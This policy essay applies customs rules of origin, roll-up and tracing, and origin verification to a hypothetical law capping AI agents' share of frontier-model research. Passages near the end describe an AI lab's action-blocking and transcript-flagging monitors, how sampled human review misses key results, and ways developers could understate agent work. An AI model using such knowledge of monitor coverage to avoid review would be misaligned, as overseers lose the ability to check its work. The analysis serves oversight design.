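A law on AI-built models would also need to measure how much the tool did. The November 2026 rule offers a partial precedent, because it regulates the use of chips by quantity. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the capacity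 of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Before this change, BIS had treated renting out computing power as outside its rules, a position it took in 2009 and repeated in 2014, according to the Wiley alert. A law on AI-built models would also have to cover rentals, since a developer can rent another company's agents without possessing them.

One possible draft would be:

*A model counts as AI-built if its training used more than 10^25 operations, AI agents able to plan and run research without step-by-step direction controlled more than a quarter of the compute spending, and the developer used their results in the training recipe.*

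The first condition would exclude the hospital's model, and the second would exclude a laboratory where AI systems only suggest code or grade answers. AI agents controlled half of the compute spending on the example model, so it would count as AI-built if the developer used the agents' findings and trained it above the size threshold. Under a content rule, the same model's AI share would have been 10 per cent or less.

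The draft has the same weaknesses as the approval rule and the compute count. A developer could credit the experiments to an employee who approved them, and more efficient agents could drop below the threshold. The one-quarter threshold is also arbitrary, although a legislator could adjust it after seeing how laboratories divide their work.

Efficient agents can fall below a threshold, and export control officials face a similar problem with small but powerful components. For some items, they therefore allow no de minimis share, meaning no amount of controlled content is small enough to be exempt. Foreign encryption technology falls under US rules if it contains any American encryption technology of a specified type. Certain chip-making machines do too if they are going to China or another country under a US arms embargo and contain even one specified American chip, although a $5 chip would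 be only 0.00001 per cent of the value of a $50 million machine.

The zero threshold covers certain equipment for making advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan added such equipment to its list in July 2023, and the Netherlands did so in September 2024. For this equipment, the threshold serves partly to fill gaps left by countries without controls of their own.

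The strictest wording concerns know-how for the hot section of a jet engine, the part exposed to burning gas. It exempts no share of this American technology, however small, when someone abroad has "redrawn, used, consulted, or otherwise commingled" it. BIS explained in 2008 that such technology keeps its American origin when engineers mix it with work from elsewhere, and that later designs based on it remain under US rules. A percentage would be a poor test here, because a few pages of know-how could determine whether an engine works or melts, whatever they cost.

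A good idea for training a model can be just as cheap relative to its effect, so a test based on share of spending could miss it. A law could add a zero threshold for such ideas, so that a model counted as AI-built whenever agents devised a central part of its training method, regardless of cost. The law shouldn't copy the word "consulted", though, because that would cover a researcher who asked an agent one question before designing an experiment.

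Deciding which methods are central would still be difficult. BIS can publish a list of jet engine technologies because they are well established and change slowly. AI developers keep their best training methods secret, so a regulator might not know what to list until a model was finished. Publishing the list would also show competitors which methods work.

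## Roll-up and tracing: counting AI work across generations of models

Developers usually build a new model by reusing code, data and training methods from the previous one, and AI agents may have produced much of that material. A law that limits AI content therefore needs a rule for inherited work. Customs officers have the same problem when a part from one factory goes into a product from another, and they solve it by roll-up or by tracing.

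Under roll-up, an input that has passed its own origin test counts as wholly originating, and the officer ignores the foreign content inside it. Under tracing, the officer follows foreign content through every stage of production.

Suppose a Mexican factory sells a pump for $100, including $40 of foreign parts. The pump's North American content is 60 per cent of its price, just enough to qualify under a 60 per cent rule. An American company puts the pump into a $400 dishwasher, along with $130 of other foreign parts. Roll-up counts the whole pump as North American, so the dishwasher has $130 of foreign content and qualifies at 67.5 per cent. Tracing also counts the pump's $40 of foreign parts, which brings the total to $170, and the dishwasher fails at 57.5 per cent.

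Manufacturers like roll-up because it needs little information. The American company only has to know that the pump qualified, and the Mexican factory can keep its list of suppliers private. But roll-up makes the dishwasher's result depend heavily on whether the pump passes its own test. With one more dollar of foreign parts, $41 in all, the pump would have failed, and an officer who counted it as wholly foreign would put the dishwasher at 42.5 per cent, 25 percentage points lower.

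The American company can count a Mexican pump as local only because of cumulation (called accumulation in the Government of Canada's regulations), which treats inputs from partner countries as domestic. Some agreements, including USMCA, also allow full cumulation, under which work done in a partner country counts even if the input failed its own test. The company could then claim the $59 of North American value in the failed pump, and the dishwasher would count as 57.25 per cent North American instead of 42.5.

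A law on AI-built models would also need a rule on cumulation. An American company might fine-tune an open model that its European developer has certified as human-made under European law. If American regulators accept the certificate, the company can count the whole model as human work. If they don't, the company has to ask the developer for records it has no right to see.

### The dispute over core car parts

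The three USMCA governments have been arguing about roll-up since 2021. The agreement sets a 75 per cent threshold for the whole car and also requires seven "core parts" to originate in North America: the engine, transmission, body and chassis, axle, suspension, steering and any advanced battery. A car company may test all seven as a single part, so a good result for one can make up for a poor one elsewhere. The governments disagreed about what happens when the group passes but one part would have failed alone.

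Suppose a car has a net cost of $30,000 and can contain up to $7,500 of foreign materials. Its engine is worth $5,000 and includes $1,750 of foreign materials, so it scores 65 per cent and would fail a 75 per cent test on its own. The other core parts are worth $7,000 and include only $750 of foreign materials. Together, the engine and the other core parts score 79 per cent and pass. The rest of the car contains $6,500 of foreign materials.

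| Reading of the agreement | Foreign materials counted | North American content | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico and Canada: all the core parts roll up | $6,500 | 78.3% | Yes |
| United States: the engine's foreign materials still count | $8,250 | 72.5% | No |

The United States argued that the core parts test and the calculation for the whole car were separate requirements, and that the lenient methods applied only to the core parts test. Mexico requested a dispute panel in January 2022, and Canada joined the case a week later.

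The panel sided with Mexico and Canada in December 2022, rejecting a separate requirement for core parts, and the governments published its report on 11 January 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Retaliation Possible After U.S. Loses USMCA Case on Auto Rules*, the panel also cited what American negotiators had told Canadian officials and the car industry during the talks, and concluded that the United States had shared the Mexican and Canadian reading at the time. Fasken's *US Loses CUSMA/USMCA Dispute on Automobile Origin Rules* (2023) notes that the later American interpretation surprised both the industry and the two governments.

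The United States could not appeal the ruling. It had to agree with its partners on how to apply it or risk retaliatory tariffs (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico and Canada prevail in automotive dispute with US*). But in July 2024 it made clear that it did not intend to comply, according to *USTR sticks to USMCA auto rules interpretation despite panel verdict* (Fortnam, 2024). USTR told Congress in its 2026 report that the governments still had no agreement and that the United States would raise the car rules in the joint review. At the end of November, ICPA still listed the ruling as unresolved.

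USTR estimates that the panel's reading could reduce North American content per vehicle by 10 to 20 per cent. The estimate comes from the losing side and relies partly on carmakers' confidential data, so outsiders can't check it. The direction of the effect is hard to dispute, though, because roll-up can only reduce the foreign content that officers count. Foreign carmakers with American plants urged the United States to adopt the panel's reading. American and Canadian industry associations asked for a settlement with enough notice to adjust, without saying which reading they preferred.

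Tracing can also fail if the list of things to trace goes out of date. NAFTA counted any car part as North American unless it was on a list that negotiators drew up in the early 1990s. As technology changed, more foreign parts were missing from the list and so counted as local, and USMCA dropped the rule. A law that traced only listed kinds of AI work would have the same weakness. A list from 2022 might have included suggested lines of code but not agents that design experiments.

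### Four generations of the same model

No published calculation appears to apply roll-up or tracing to AI research, so the figures here are illustrative. In this example, half of each new model's value comes from its predecessor's code, data and methods. Agents account for 30 per cent of the other half, close to their 28.6 per cent share of research labour on the example model. The assumed legal limit is 25 per cent AI content, and people made the first model without AI.

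With tracing, the AI content of each generation is:

*AI content = c × predecessor's AI content + (1 − c) × b*

Here *c* is the inherited share of the model's value (50 per cent) and *b* is the AI content of the new work (30 per cent). The first generation has 15 per cent AI content, all from new work. The second inherits half of that and adds another 15 points, for a total of 22.5 per cent. Roll-up uses the same formula but sets the predecessor's AI content to zero if the predecessor passed the test. If the predecessor failed, a strict rule would set its AI content to 100 per cent.

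| Generation | Tracing | Roll-up | Roll-up, if the line starts from a failed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 65% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 15% | 65% |
| 3 | 26.25% | 15% | 65% |
| 4 | 28.1% | 15% | 65% |
| Long run | 30% | 15% | 65% |

If each model inherits half its content from its predecessor and agents do 30 per cent of the new work, traced AI content crosses a 25 per cent limit in the third generation and approaches 30 per cent. After *n* generations it is *b* × (1 − *c*ⁿ), where *b* is agents' share of the new work and *c* is the inherited share. In the long run, a 25 per cent limit on traced content therefore limits agents to 25 per cent of new work. With roll-up, agents could do up to 50 per cent of the new work in every generation, because the inherited half always counts as human.

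The gap widens when models inherit more. If 80 per cent of each model's value came from the previous one, agents could do all of the new work, and every model would pass under roll-up with 20 per cent AI content. Traced content would rise from 20 to 36 to 49 per cent over the first three generations and reach 89 per cent by the tenth. A developer could raise the inherited share by releasing small updates more often. Its models would then pass under roll-up even if agents did all the new research on each successor, which is the kind of development that the sponsors of the 2026 bills most want to stop.

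The strict version is far too harsh after a failure. A model that inherits half its value from a failed predecessor starts at 50 per cent AI content, so it would fail even if people did all of the new work. Full cumulation would be gentler because it would still count the human work in the failed model. Suppose a model fails with 30 per cent AI content, and the developer then cuts agents' share of the new work to 20 per cent. If the successor inherits half its value, it would have 25 per cent AI content under full cumulation and just pass, but 60 per cent under the strict rule.

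These results depend heavily on the inherited share, which nobody knows how to measure. Developers don't sell their old code and methods to themselves, so there is no price for them. Using the original cost could make the inherited share very small when budgets are growing. If a developer reuses work that cost $100 million in a $1 billion project, the inherited share is 10 per cent, and the first model already has 27 per cent AI content and would fail under either method. Using the replacement cost could give a much higher share if people would redo the work, or a much lower one if cheap agents would.

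The AI content of new work is also unlikely to stay at 30 per cent. If it rose by 15 points with each generation, traced content would be 15, 30, 45 and then 60 per cent. Roll-up would give 15, 22.5 and 30 per cent, then jump to 87.5 per cent in the fourth generation because the third model had failed. A regulator relying on roll-up would be warned one generation later and would then get an exaggerated figure.

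### Shared code as a mixed stock

Much of what a model inherits comes from a codebase that people and agents have edited for years. The nearest equivalent in customs is a bin of identical parts from several countries. Trade lawyers call such parts fungible, which Global Affairs Canada (2021) defines as commercially interchangeable and essentially identical in their properties. A pump factory can choose an accounting method and apply it to a whole bin of bearings, instead of working out which bearing went into which pump.

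For example, a factory puts 600 Canadian bearings in a bin on Monday and 400 identical Chinese ones on Tuesday. On Wednesday it uses 500 of them.

| Accounting method | Canadian bearings used | Chinese bearings used |
|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 500 | 0 |
| Last in, first out | 100 | 400 |
| Average | 300 | 200 |

The choice matters less than it seems to, because the factory will eventually empty the bin and every Chinese bearing will count against some pump. Code is never used up, so a developer that used "first in, first out" could assign the same old human-written code to every new model and never count the agents' work.

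Lines of code aren't interchangeable either, and an average ignores that one line may control how the model learns while another prints a progress message. If agents wrote 400,000 lines of a million-line codebase, its average AI content is 40 per cent. But if the developer used only 200,000 of the million lines to train the example model, and agents wrote 150,000 of those, the figure for that model should be 75 per cent.

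Tracking individual lines would be more accurate. *Annex IV.5*, part of an older Canadian trade agreement, uses the term "origin identifier" for any mark that shows whether a fungible material is originating. Version-control software already provides something similar by recording which account last changed each line. But the account isn't always the author's. An employee can paste in an agent's code under their own name, and an agent that only reformats a file can appear to have written all of it.

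The annex also defines an "opening inventory", the stock on hand when a company chooses its accounting method. For a codebase, this would be everything written before the law took effect. The simplest rule would count all of it as human work, as the calculation above does for the first model's predecessor. Developers would then have a reason to let agents rewrite as much code as possible before the starting date.

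### When a line of models becomes clean again

With tracing, the effect of old AI work fades as long as each generation adds enough new human work. If models inherit half their value, 40 points of AI content in one generation contribute only 1.25 points five generations later. A regulator could stop tracing there and lose little accuracy. But if models inherit 80 per cent, the 40 points still contribute 13. A training method that agents devised may matter as much to the fifth model as to the first, whatever its share of the value.

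A proposal in copyright law treats inheritance differently. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros*, consider a developer that trains a model on novels without permission, filters recognisable passages out of its outputs, and trains a second model on what remains. The developer then repeats the process to train a third. A novelist who sues over the third model must normally show that the developer had access to her book and that the output is substantially similar to it. After two rounds of filtering, she may find no similar passage, even though the model benefited from her work.

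Their solution adapts a doctrine from American criminal procedure, under which courts exclude evidence that the police obtained through an illegal search. It has five steps:

1. A court finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully.
2. The plaintiff shows that a later model is "principally derived" from it.
3. The court presumes that the later model is tainted, which shifts the burden of proof to its developer.
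4. The developer tries to rebut the presumption.
5. If the developer can't, the court chooses a remedy, such as a royalty, an order to disable the affected component or, in exceptional cases, destruction of the model.

The "principally derived" test has no fixed percentage. A later model meets it if its developer started from the unlawful model's weights, distilled that model, merged it with another, or relied heavily on its outputs as training data. This is much stricter on distillation than the substantial transformation test, under which a student model could get a new origin from whoever trained it.

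A developer can rebut the presumption in two ways. It can show a clean lineage through auditable records of independent and lawful training, or it can show that it has removed the taint. It can remove the taint by retraining the model from scratch on clean data or by "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular training data from a finished model. Independent audits would have to confirm that the removal worked, and filtering the old model's outputs would not be enough.

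Mukherjee and Chang put the burden of proof on developers because developers hold the records. They cite a similar rule in US patent law, under which a manufacturer may have to prove that it did not use a patented process. Copyright law currently has no general rule of inherited taint. The legal scholar Mark Lemley warned in 2017 that a strict rule of this kind could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing. Mukherjee and Chang reply that their presumption is rebuttable and applies only after a court has found an infringement. They accept that a later model's worthwhile purpose could not excuse the original wrong. They expect the cost of tracking training data to fall as standard tools appear, which is plausible but unproven.

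In customs terms, this taint works like strict roll-up after a failure. A principally derived model is presumed tainted as a whole, even if its developer added a lot of clean material, and it can taint its own successors. If the model is built from separable components, the taint may be limited to some of them. The presumption does not apply to a model that draws only slightly on a tainted one.

The proposed cures would not work well for AI assistance. Retraining the example model on new data would remove the influence of the old data, but the developer would still be using a recipe that agents designed. To remove the agents' contribution, people would have to redo the research without knowing the results. Software companies use similar "clean rooms", where engineers write a new program without looking at the original code. Paying researchers to repeat the agents' work on the example model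 would cost an estimated $400 million, and none of them could have read the agents' findings.

The presumption is easier to borrow. A regulator could presume that the successor to an AI-built model is also AI-built, and let the developer rebut that by tracing the successor's actual AI content. In the earlier example, where the failed model had 30 per cent AI content, the developer could use its records to show that the successor had only 25 per cent. Developers that didn't contest the presumption would not have to trace anything.

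## Proving origin and checking the claim

A developer can trace AI contributions to its model only if it has kept records of who did the work. Customs officers depend on similar records because they rarely see products being made. They mostly accept what importers and suppliers declare, then check a small share of the declarations later.

Suppose an American company exports dishwashers to Canada under USMCA's lower tariff. Either the company or its Canadian customer can certify that the dishwashers qualify. There is no official form, but the certificate has to identify the certifier, the product and the origin rule it meets, among other things. One certificate can cover a year of identical shipments. The company would normally support the certificate with declarations from the suppliers whose parts it counts as North American. The company and its customer both have to keep their records for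 at least five years. If Canadian officials have doubts, they can send a questionnaire or ask to visit the factory. The company may refuse a visit, but the officials can then deny the lower tariff.

A company that isn't sure how a rule applies can ask customs for an advance ruling, which binds customs as long as the company described the facts correctly. Unifyia used a similar procedure for its software.

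In the United States, penalties for false declarations depend on how culpable the importer was. If a false claim of origin on a $1 million shipment avoids $50,000 in duty, the maximum penalty is $100,000 for negligence, $200,000 for gross negligence, and the full value of the goods on the American market for fraud. An importer that reports its own mistake before it learns of an investigation pays much less.

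### Proving that something is absent

An importer who wants a lower tariff has to show that enough of the product comes from the right place. If a supplier's declaration is missing, the customs officer treats that supplier's part as foreign, so the importer has a good reason to keep its paperwork in order.

A laboratory under a limit on AI content would have the opposite incentive. It would have to show that agents did no more than a certain share of the work, and any unrecorded agent work would make its model look more human-made. Manufacturers face the same incentive under the de minimis rule in export control, since an American part they overlook isn't counted toward the threshold.

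The United States has dealt with this problem most forcefully through the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022. Customs presumes that goods made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang are the product of forced labour, and bars them. An importer of cotton shirts can get them released by showing that none of the cotton came from Xinjiang, which may mean documenting every stage from the farm to the sewing factory. If some of the cotton did come from Xinjiang, the importer needs "clear and convincing" evidence that nobody was forced to work.

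A law on AI-built models could likewise count all undocumented research as AI work. If the developer of the example model had records for only $220 million of its researchers' $250 million of work, the other $30 million would count as AI work, raising the AI share of research labour from 28.6 to 37.1 per cent.

This presumption would disadvantage human work, which leaves fewer traces. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems produce extensive logs and other intermediate outputs, which make their work easier to audit than the same work by people. An agent's idea appears in a timestamped transcript, while a researcher might think of hers on a walk and mention it over lunch. A developer could monitor its staff as closely as its agents, but Chan and colleagues consider continuous monitoring of people impractical and socially unacceptable. A regulator would therefore have good evidence of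 the agents' work but not of the combined work of people and agents.

### How companies respond to origin rules

Some companies that qualify for a lower tariff don't claim it. *Rules of Origin and Differences between Tariff Levels in EFTA and in the EC* (Herin, 1986) found that about a quarter of exports to the European Community from a neighbouring free trade group, which then included Sweden and Austria, paid the full tariff. Herin linked this to paperwork costing 3 to 5 per cent of the goods' value. *Rules of Origin in North-South Preferential Trading Arrangements* (Anson, Cadot and colleagues, 2005) estimated that complying with NAFTA's rules cost Mexican exporters about 6 per cent of the value of their goods on average, while the average tariff saving was 4 per cent. Administrative costs alone took up 47 per cent of the saving.

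Those estimates may be too high. *New Evidence on Preference Utilization* (Keck and Lendle, 2012) examined imports into Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States and found that companies often claimed the lower tariff even when the saving or the shipment was very small. They wouldn't do that if compliance usually cost several per cent of a shipment's value. Use of the lower tariff rose with the size of the shipment, which suggests that part of the cost is fixed.

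Fixed costs would matter for AI too. A $5 million system for recording who did what would add 0.5 per cent to the example model's budget but double the cost of a $5 million model. A small developer might accept an "AI-built" label to avoid the paperwork if the label carried only light obligations. A public register of AI-built models would then include some built mostly by people, just as trade statistics show full tariffs charged on goods that could have entered at a lower rate.

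Origin rules also change what companies buy. In *From Final Goods to Inputs*, Conconi, García-Santana and colleagues (2018) identified the inputs that each NAFTA rule discouraged manufacturers from buying outside North America. Where the rules gave manufacturers a reason to buy within the region, Mexico's imports of those inputs from other countries fell considerably relative to its imports from NAFTA partners. A rule on finished cars or clothes can thus work like a tariff on foreign parts or cloth. A limit on AI content would probably affect suppliers in the same way, with developers asking the companies that sell them training data to certify that people wrote it.

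A rule can also be so strict that it lowers local content instead of raising it. Head, Mayer and Melitz (2024) call this *The Laffer Curve for Rules of Origin*, after the idea that a government can raise a tax so far that it collects less money, and apply it to the North American car industry. In an invented example, three carmakers would each use 55 per cent local content if there were no rule. Under the rule, they pay a tariff of $750 on each car that fails it.

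| | Cost per car of reaching 62.5% | Cost per car of reaching 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Carmaker A | $200 | $500 |
| Carmaker B | $400 | $1,000 |
| Carmaker C | $600 | $1,500 |

At a threshold of 62.5 per cent, all three comply because complying is cheaper than paying the tariff. At 75 per cent, only A complies. B and C pay the tariff and go back to 55 per cent local content, so the average falls to 61.7 per cent, lower than under the weaker rule.

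The same could happen with a threshold of 75 per cent human content if models that failed it only needed an expensive licence. A developer that found the threshold too costly to meet would buy the licence and then have no reason to limit its agents' contribution. Banning those models would remove that option but give developers a stronger reason to move the work abroad or misreport it.

### Goods in disguise

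Importers misreport origin too. A common method is to send Chinese goods to a third country, change the labels and export them again as local products. American officials call this transshipment, although the word also refers to the legitimate transfer of cargo from one ship to another.

President Trump's order of 31 July 2025 set a 40 per cent duty on goods that importers had rerouted through third countries to evade his country-by-country tariffs. It also required officials to publish a list every six months of the countries and factories involved. The order didn't specify how much work in the third country would make a shipment legitimate, so the maker of a Vietnamese bicycle with Chinese tubing couldn't be sure whether the duty applied. The Justice Department set up a task force on trade fraud the following month.

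In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency law behind those tariffs did not authorise them, which also removed the basis for the 40 per cent duty. But the government has kept looking for rerouted goods. Law360's *White House Aims Customs AI Tool At Chinese Tariff Evasion* reports that in August 2026 the White House named more than 40 countries whose exports to the United States carry a heightened risk of transshipment, and that officials were working on an AI tool to help with enforcement.

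An older dispute about pencils shows how investigators can test a claim of origin without tracing individual items. A competitor accused Royal Brush, an American importer, of bringing in Chinese pencils through the Philippines to avoid anti-dumping duties. Customs officers visited the Philippine factory and concluded that it couldn't have made as many pencils as it was exporting. For example, a factory that can make 10,000 pencils a day for 250 days a year can make at most 2.5 million, so it can't be the source of 4 million pencils exported that year.

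Customs withheld the capacity figures from Royal Brush because they were the factory's business secrets. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that this was unfair because the company couldn't answer evidence it hadn't seen. It also held that Customs should have found a way to share the figures under a protective order. A regulator would face the same conflict if it used one AI company's confidential data to judge another's claims.

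### Records an AI laboratory could offer

Commit logs, which record who changed the code, are the nearest thing a laboratory has to a parts list. Even if every account name were accurate, the share of code that agents wrote would be a poor measure of their contribution. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed on its blog that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader of the blog objected more broadly that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes the work a company chooses to do. For example, an agent might write 50,000 lines of code for charts that nobody would have paid an engineer to draw. The AI share of the code would rise even though people were doing as much work as before.

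Agent transcripts are more detailed, and an inspector could see what a researcher asked for, what the agent tried and which result it recommended. But the transcript usually ends when the agent delivers its answer, so it won't show whether the researcher used the recommendation, ignored it, or combined it with a colleague's suggestion. A large laboratory also produces far too many transcripts for a team of inspectors to read.

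Compute accounts show which project used which chips and for how long. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. A power bill or a chip purchase is harder to fake than an estimate of who had an idea. But the accounts don't show who chose the experiments unless the developer also records whether a person or an agent launched each job.

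Nor do they settle how much of an improvement came from the AI and how much from the chips. METR attributed 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half once the growth in research compute is taken into account. One model he uses is:

*Software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45*

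Labour here includes both people and AI. Doubling labour alone would speed up progress by 46 per cent, while doubling both labour and compute would double the rate of progress. Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. So someone could credit AI with some of the compute's effect, since the company might not have bought the extra chips without AI. Better accounts wouldn't resolve this, because people could agree on the spending figures and still disagree about causes.

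Approval records don't show that anyone thought before clicking, and they have to be judged against the amount of work people are supposed to approve. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

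The pencil investigators' method could help here. Suppose 100 employees approve 40,000 changes in a month with 20 working days, and each employee spends two hours a day on review. Together they have 4,000 hours, or six minutes per change. That may be enough for a small correction but not for a new training method. If the figure were 20 seconds, an inspector could reject the claim of careful review without interviewing anyone. A plausible figure would prove much less, since employees might have spent the time on something else.

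### Anthropic's indicators

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and agents did each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the tasks on a six-level automation scale devised by the research group Epoch AI.

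A regulator could get almost any answer from these ratings by choosing where on the scale AI work begins.

| Lowest level that counts as AI work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI collaborates with people | Over 90% |
| AI leads and people supervise | About 26% |
| AI works entirely alone | 0% |

Under a 25 per cent limit on AI content, Anthropic would fail on the first definition, narrowly fail on the second and pass easily on the third. The choice of definition would affect the result more than any likely error in the ratings, but it's still awkward that a company's own model does the rating. Customs officers wouldn't accept a certificate of origin filled in by a factory's machines unless they had some way to check it.

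The oversight figures come from two monitoring systems. One checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. The other examines finished work. Each week it flags around 100,000 transcripts for a closer look and passes the 50 with the highest priority to people, or about one in 2,000. These are safety checks, and employees presumably read many other transcripts in their work, so the figures can't be used to estimate how much research escapes human review.

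Anthropic reported on compute for a single week, 13 to 20 July. A week is a reasonable sample for a voluntary report, but under a legal limit, a developer that knew the week in advance could schedule its agents' largest experiments for the week after.

Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures like these, verify safety practices and report incidents. This resembles a permanent factory visit and would address much of the concern about self-assessment. But the public might still learn little, because in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

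### Disclosure by law

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would give the federal government access to figures that companies already keep. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the bill, which is H.R. 10180 in PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act*. It concerns the agreements under which NIST, the federal standards institute, tests frontier models before their release. NIST could no longer sign such an agreement unless the developer promised to disclose, on request, how far it had used AI in researching and developing the model. The bill gives three examples of what NIST might ask for:

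- any measure of this use that the developer keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much AI was used without human review
- a description of the method behind the estimate

NIST would also have to test whether the new model could carry out AI research by itself. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Rep. George Whitesides' office, presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

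Asking for the method is the most useful part of the bill. If one developer reported 5 per cent unreviewed work and another 40 per cent, NIST could find out whether the first had counted every one-click approval as a review. But the bill doesn't define human review, so NIST would have to make the figures comparable itself. The bill also doesn't require record-keeping or set penalties of its own. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Harrigan stresses that the bill creates no new mandates and that working with NIST remains voluntary. An importer that declines to certify origin pays the full tariff, whereas a developer that declined to sign would lose only the federal evaluation.

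Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would make disclosure compulsory. Its August 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, covers developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. These developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, and an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change. The proposal is based on American securities law, which requires listed companies to publish quarterly accounts and report major events in between.

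ARI prefers measures that an auditor can check. In each of four categories of research and development, a developer would report the share of compute that went to autonomous work. Its own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that agents had replaced, would only supplement this. It would also report what share of autonomous outputs a person had examined, and whether its oversight was meaningful. For that, ARI asks whether:

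- people can and do intervene before an agent's output enters the wider research process
- the volume and speed of the output leave supervisors time to assess it properly
- supervisors have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
- review procedures give people real control over autonomous decisions

The second condition applies the pencil factory test to reviewers. Together, the conditions would also limit an obvious way to game the compute figure. Agents directed half of the example model's compute, so the developer could report 50 per cent autonomous work, or it could report none by arguing that an employee had approved every experiment. If it reported none, it would have to explain how the employee had time to assess the experiments.

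Checking a random sample of outputs is more useful for finding common faults than for identifying important contributions. Suppose agents produce 10,000 results and people check a random 2 per cent. The reviewers will almost certainly find a fault that affects one result in 20. But they have a 98 per cent chance of missing the single result that changed the training recipe, which could be the strongest evidence that AI had improved its successor. A regulator could instead start from the finished recipe and ask the developer to document where each major change came from.

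ARI returned to the subject in October, proposing that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to build new models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026). DiMolfetta notes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026) that the proposal came as a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

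The August blueprint borrows some of the methods that make customs declarations credible. Developers would have to keep internal records, and a regulator that doubted a filing could send examiners to inspect those records. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records, but would be protected if they corrected their own errors in good faith. Chan and colleagues also recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals, which would reveal less about any one company.

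ARI also promises that no developer will be penalised merely for a truthful disclosure. Developers would therefore have little reason to lie, and the filings could be a good way to learn how much research AI does. A legal limit on AI content would break the promise, because a truthful report of 26 per cent under a 25 per cent limit could stop a billion-dollar project. If legislators wanted both disclosure and a limit, they would get more reliable figures by collecting them for a few years before setting the limit, though developers that expected one might start understating AI's share early.

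## Where the comparison breaks down

Nobody seems to have published a full argument for using origin rules to regulate AI-built models, but a legislator who set a limit on AI content would be relying on four premises:

1. A model, or its improvement over the previous one, divides into a human share and an AI share.
2. Either people or AI did each step of the work.
3. The AI share measures what the legislator is worried about.
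4. If any of this is only roughly true, a workable convention is good enough.

All four are reasonable for pumps and dishwashers. For AI models, a convention could settle how to divide an improvement or classify a joint decision, but it wouldn't help if the share measured the wrong thing.

### Dividing a capability gain

Costs can be divided into shares that add up to the total, but capability gains don't have to add up this way. Accountants record each dollar of the example model's $1 billion on one line of the budget, so the lines add up to the total even if people disagree about which of them count as AI work.

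Suppose the example model scores 50 points higher than its predecessor on some test. The researchers would have gained 20 points without the agents. The agents would have gained nothing without the researchers, because nobody would have set them a goal or noticed when they went wrong. If each side's share is the part of the gain that would be lost without it, the agents' share is 30 points, or 60 per cent, and the researchers' share is all 50, or 100 per cent. The shares add up to 160 per cent because the 30 points that needed both sides are counted twice.

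Economists often divide joint gains with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It gives each party the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over all the orders in which the parties could have joined.

| Order of joining | Points people add | Points AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| People first, then AI | 20 | 30 |
| AI first, then people | 50 | 0 |
| Average | 35 | 15 |

The Shapley value assigns 70 per cent of the gain to people and 30 per cent to AI. The shares always add up to 100 per cent, and Shapley proved that no other method meets a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving nothing to a party that never adds anything.

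To use this method, a regulator would have to know what each side could have done alone. The 20 points are an estimate of what the researchers would have gained without AI, in a project that never took place. If they could have gained 30, AI's share would fall to 20 per cent and the model would be within a 25 per cent limit.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose the regulator adds compute as a third party, reasoning that neither people nor agents could have gained anything without chips. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives people 40 per cent, compute 40 per cent and AI 20 per cent. The model now passes where it failed before, even though the research is unchanged.

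Part of a model's improvement may not come from any contributor, human or AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speed-up in AI happened because progress became easier, for example through reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers), rather than because anyone put in more research effort. A law that could credit only people or AI would have to assign that part to one of them.

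A defender of shares could reply that improvements in AI often multiply. Suppose researchers find a method that doubles training efficiency, and agents find another that makes training 1.5 times as efficient. Together they make it three times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication turns into addition:

*log 2 + log 1.5 = log 3*

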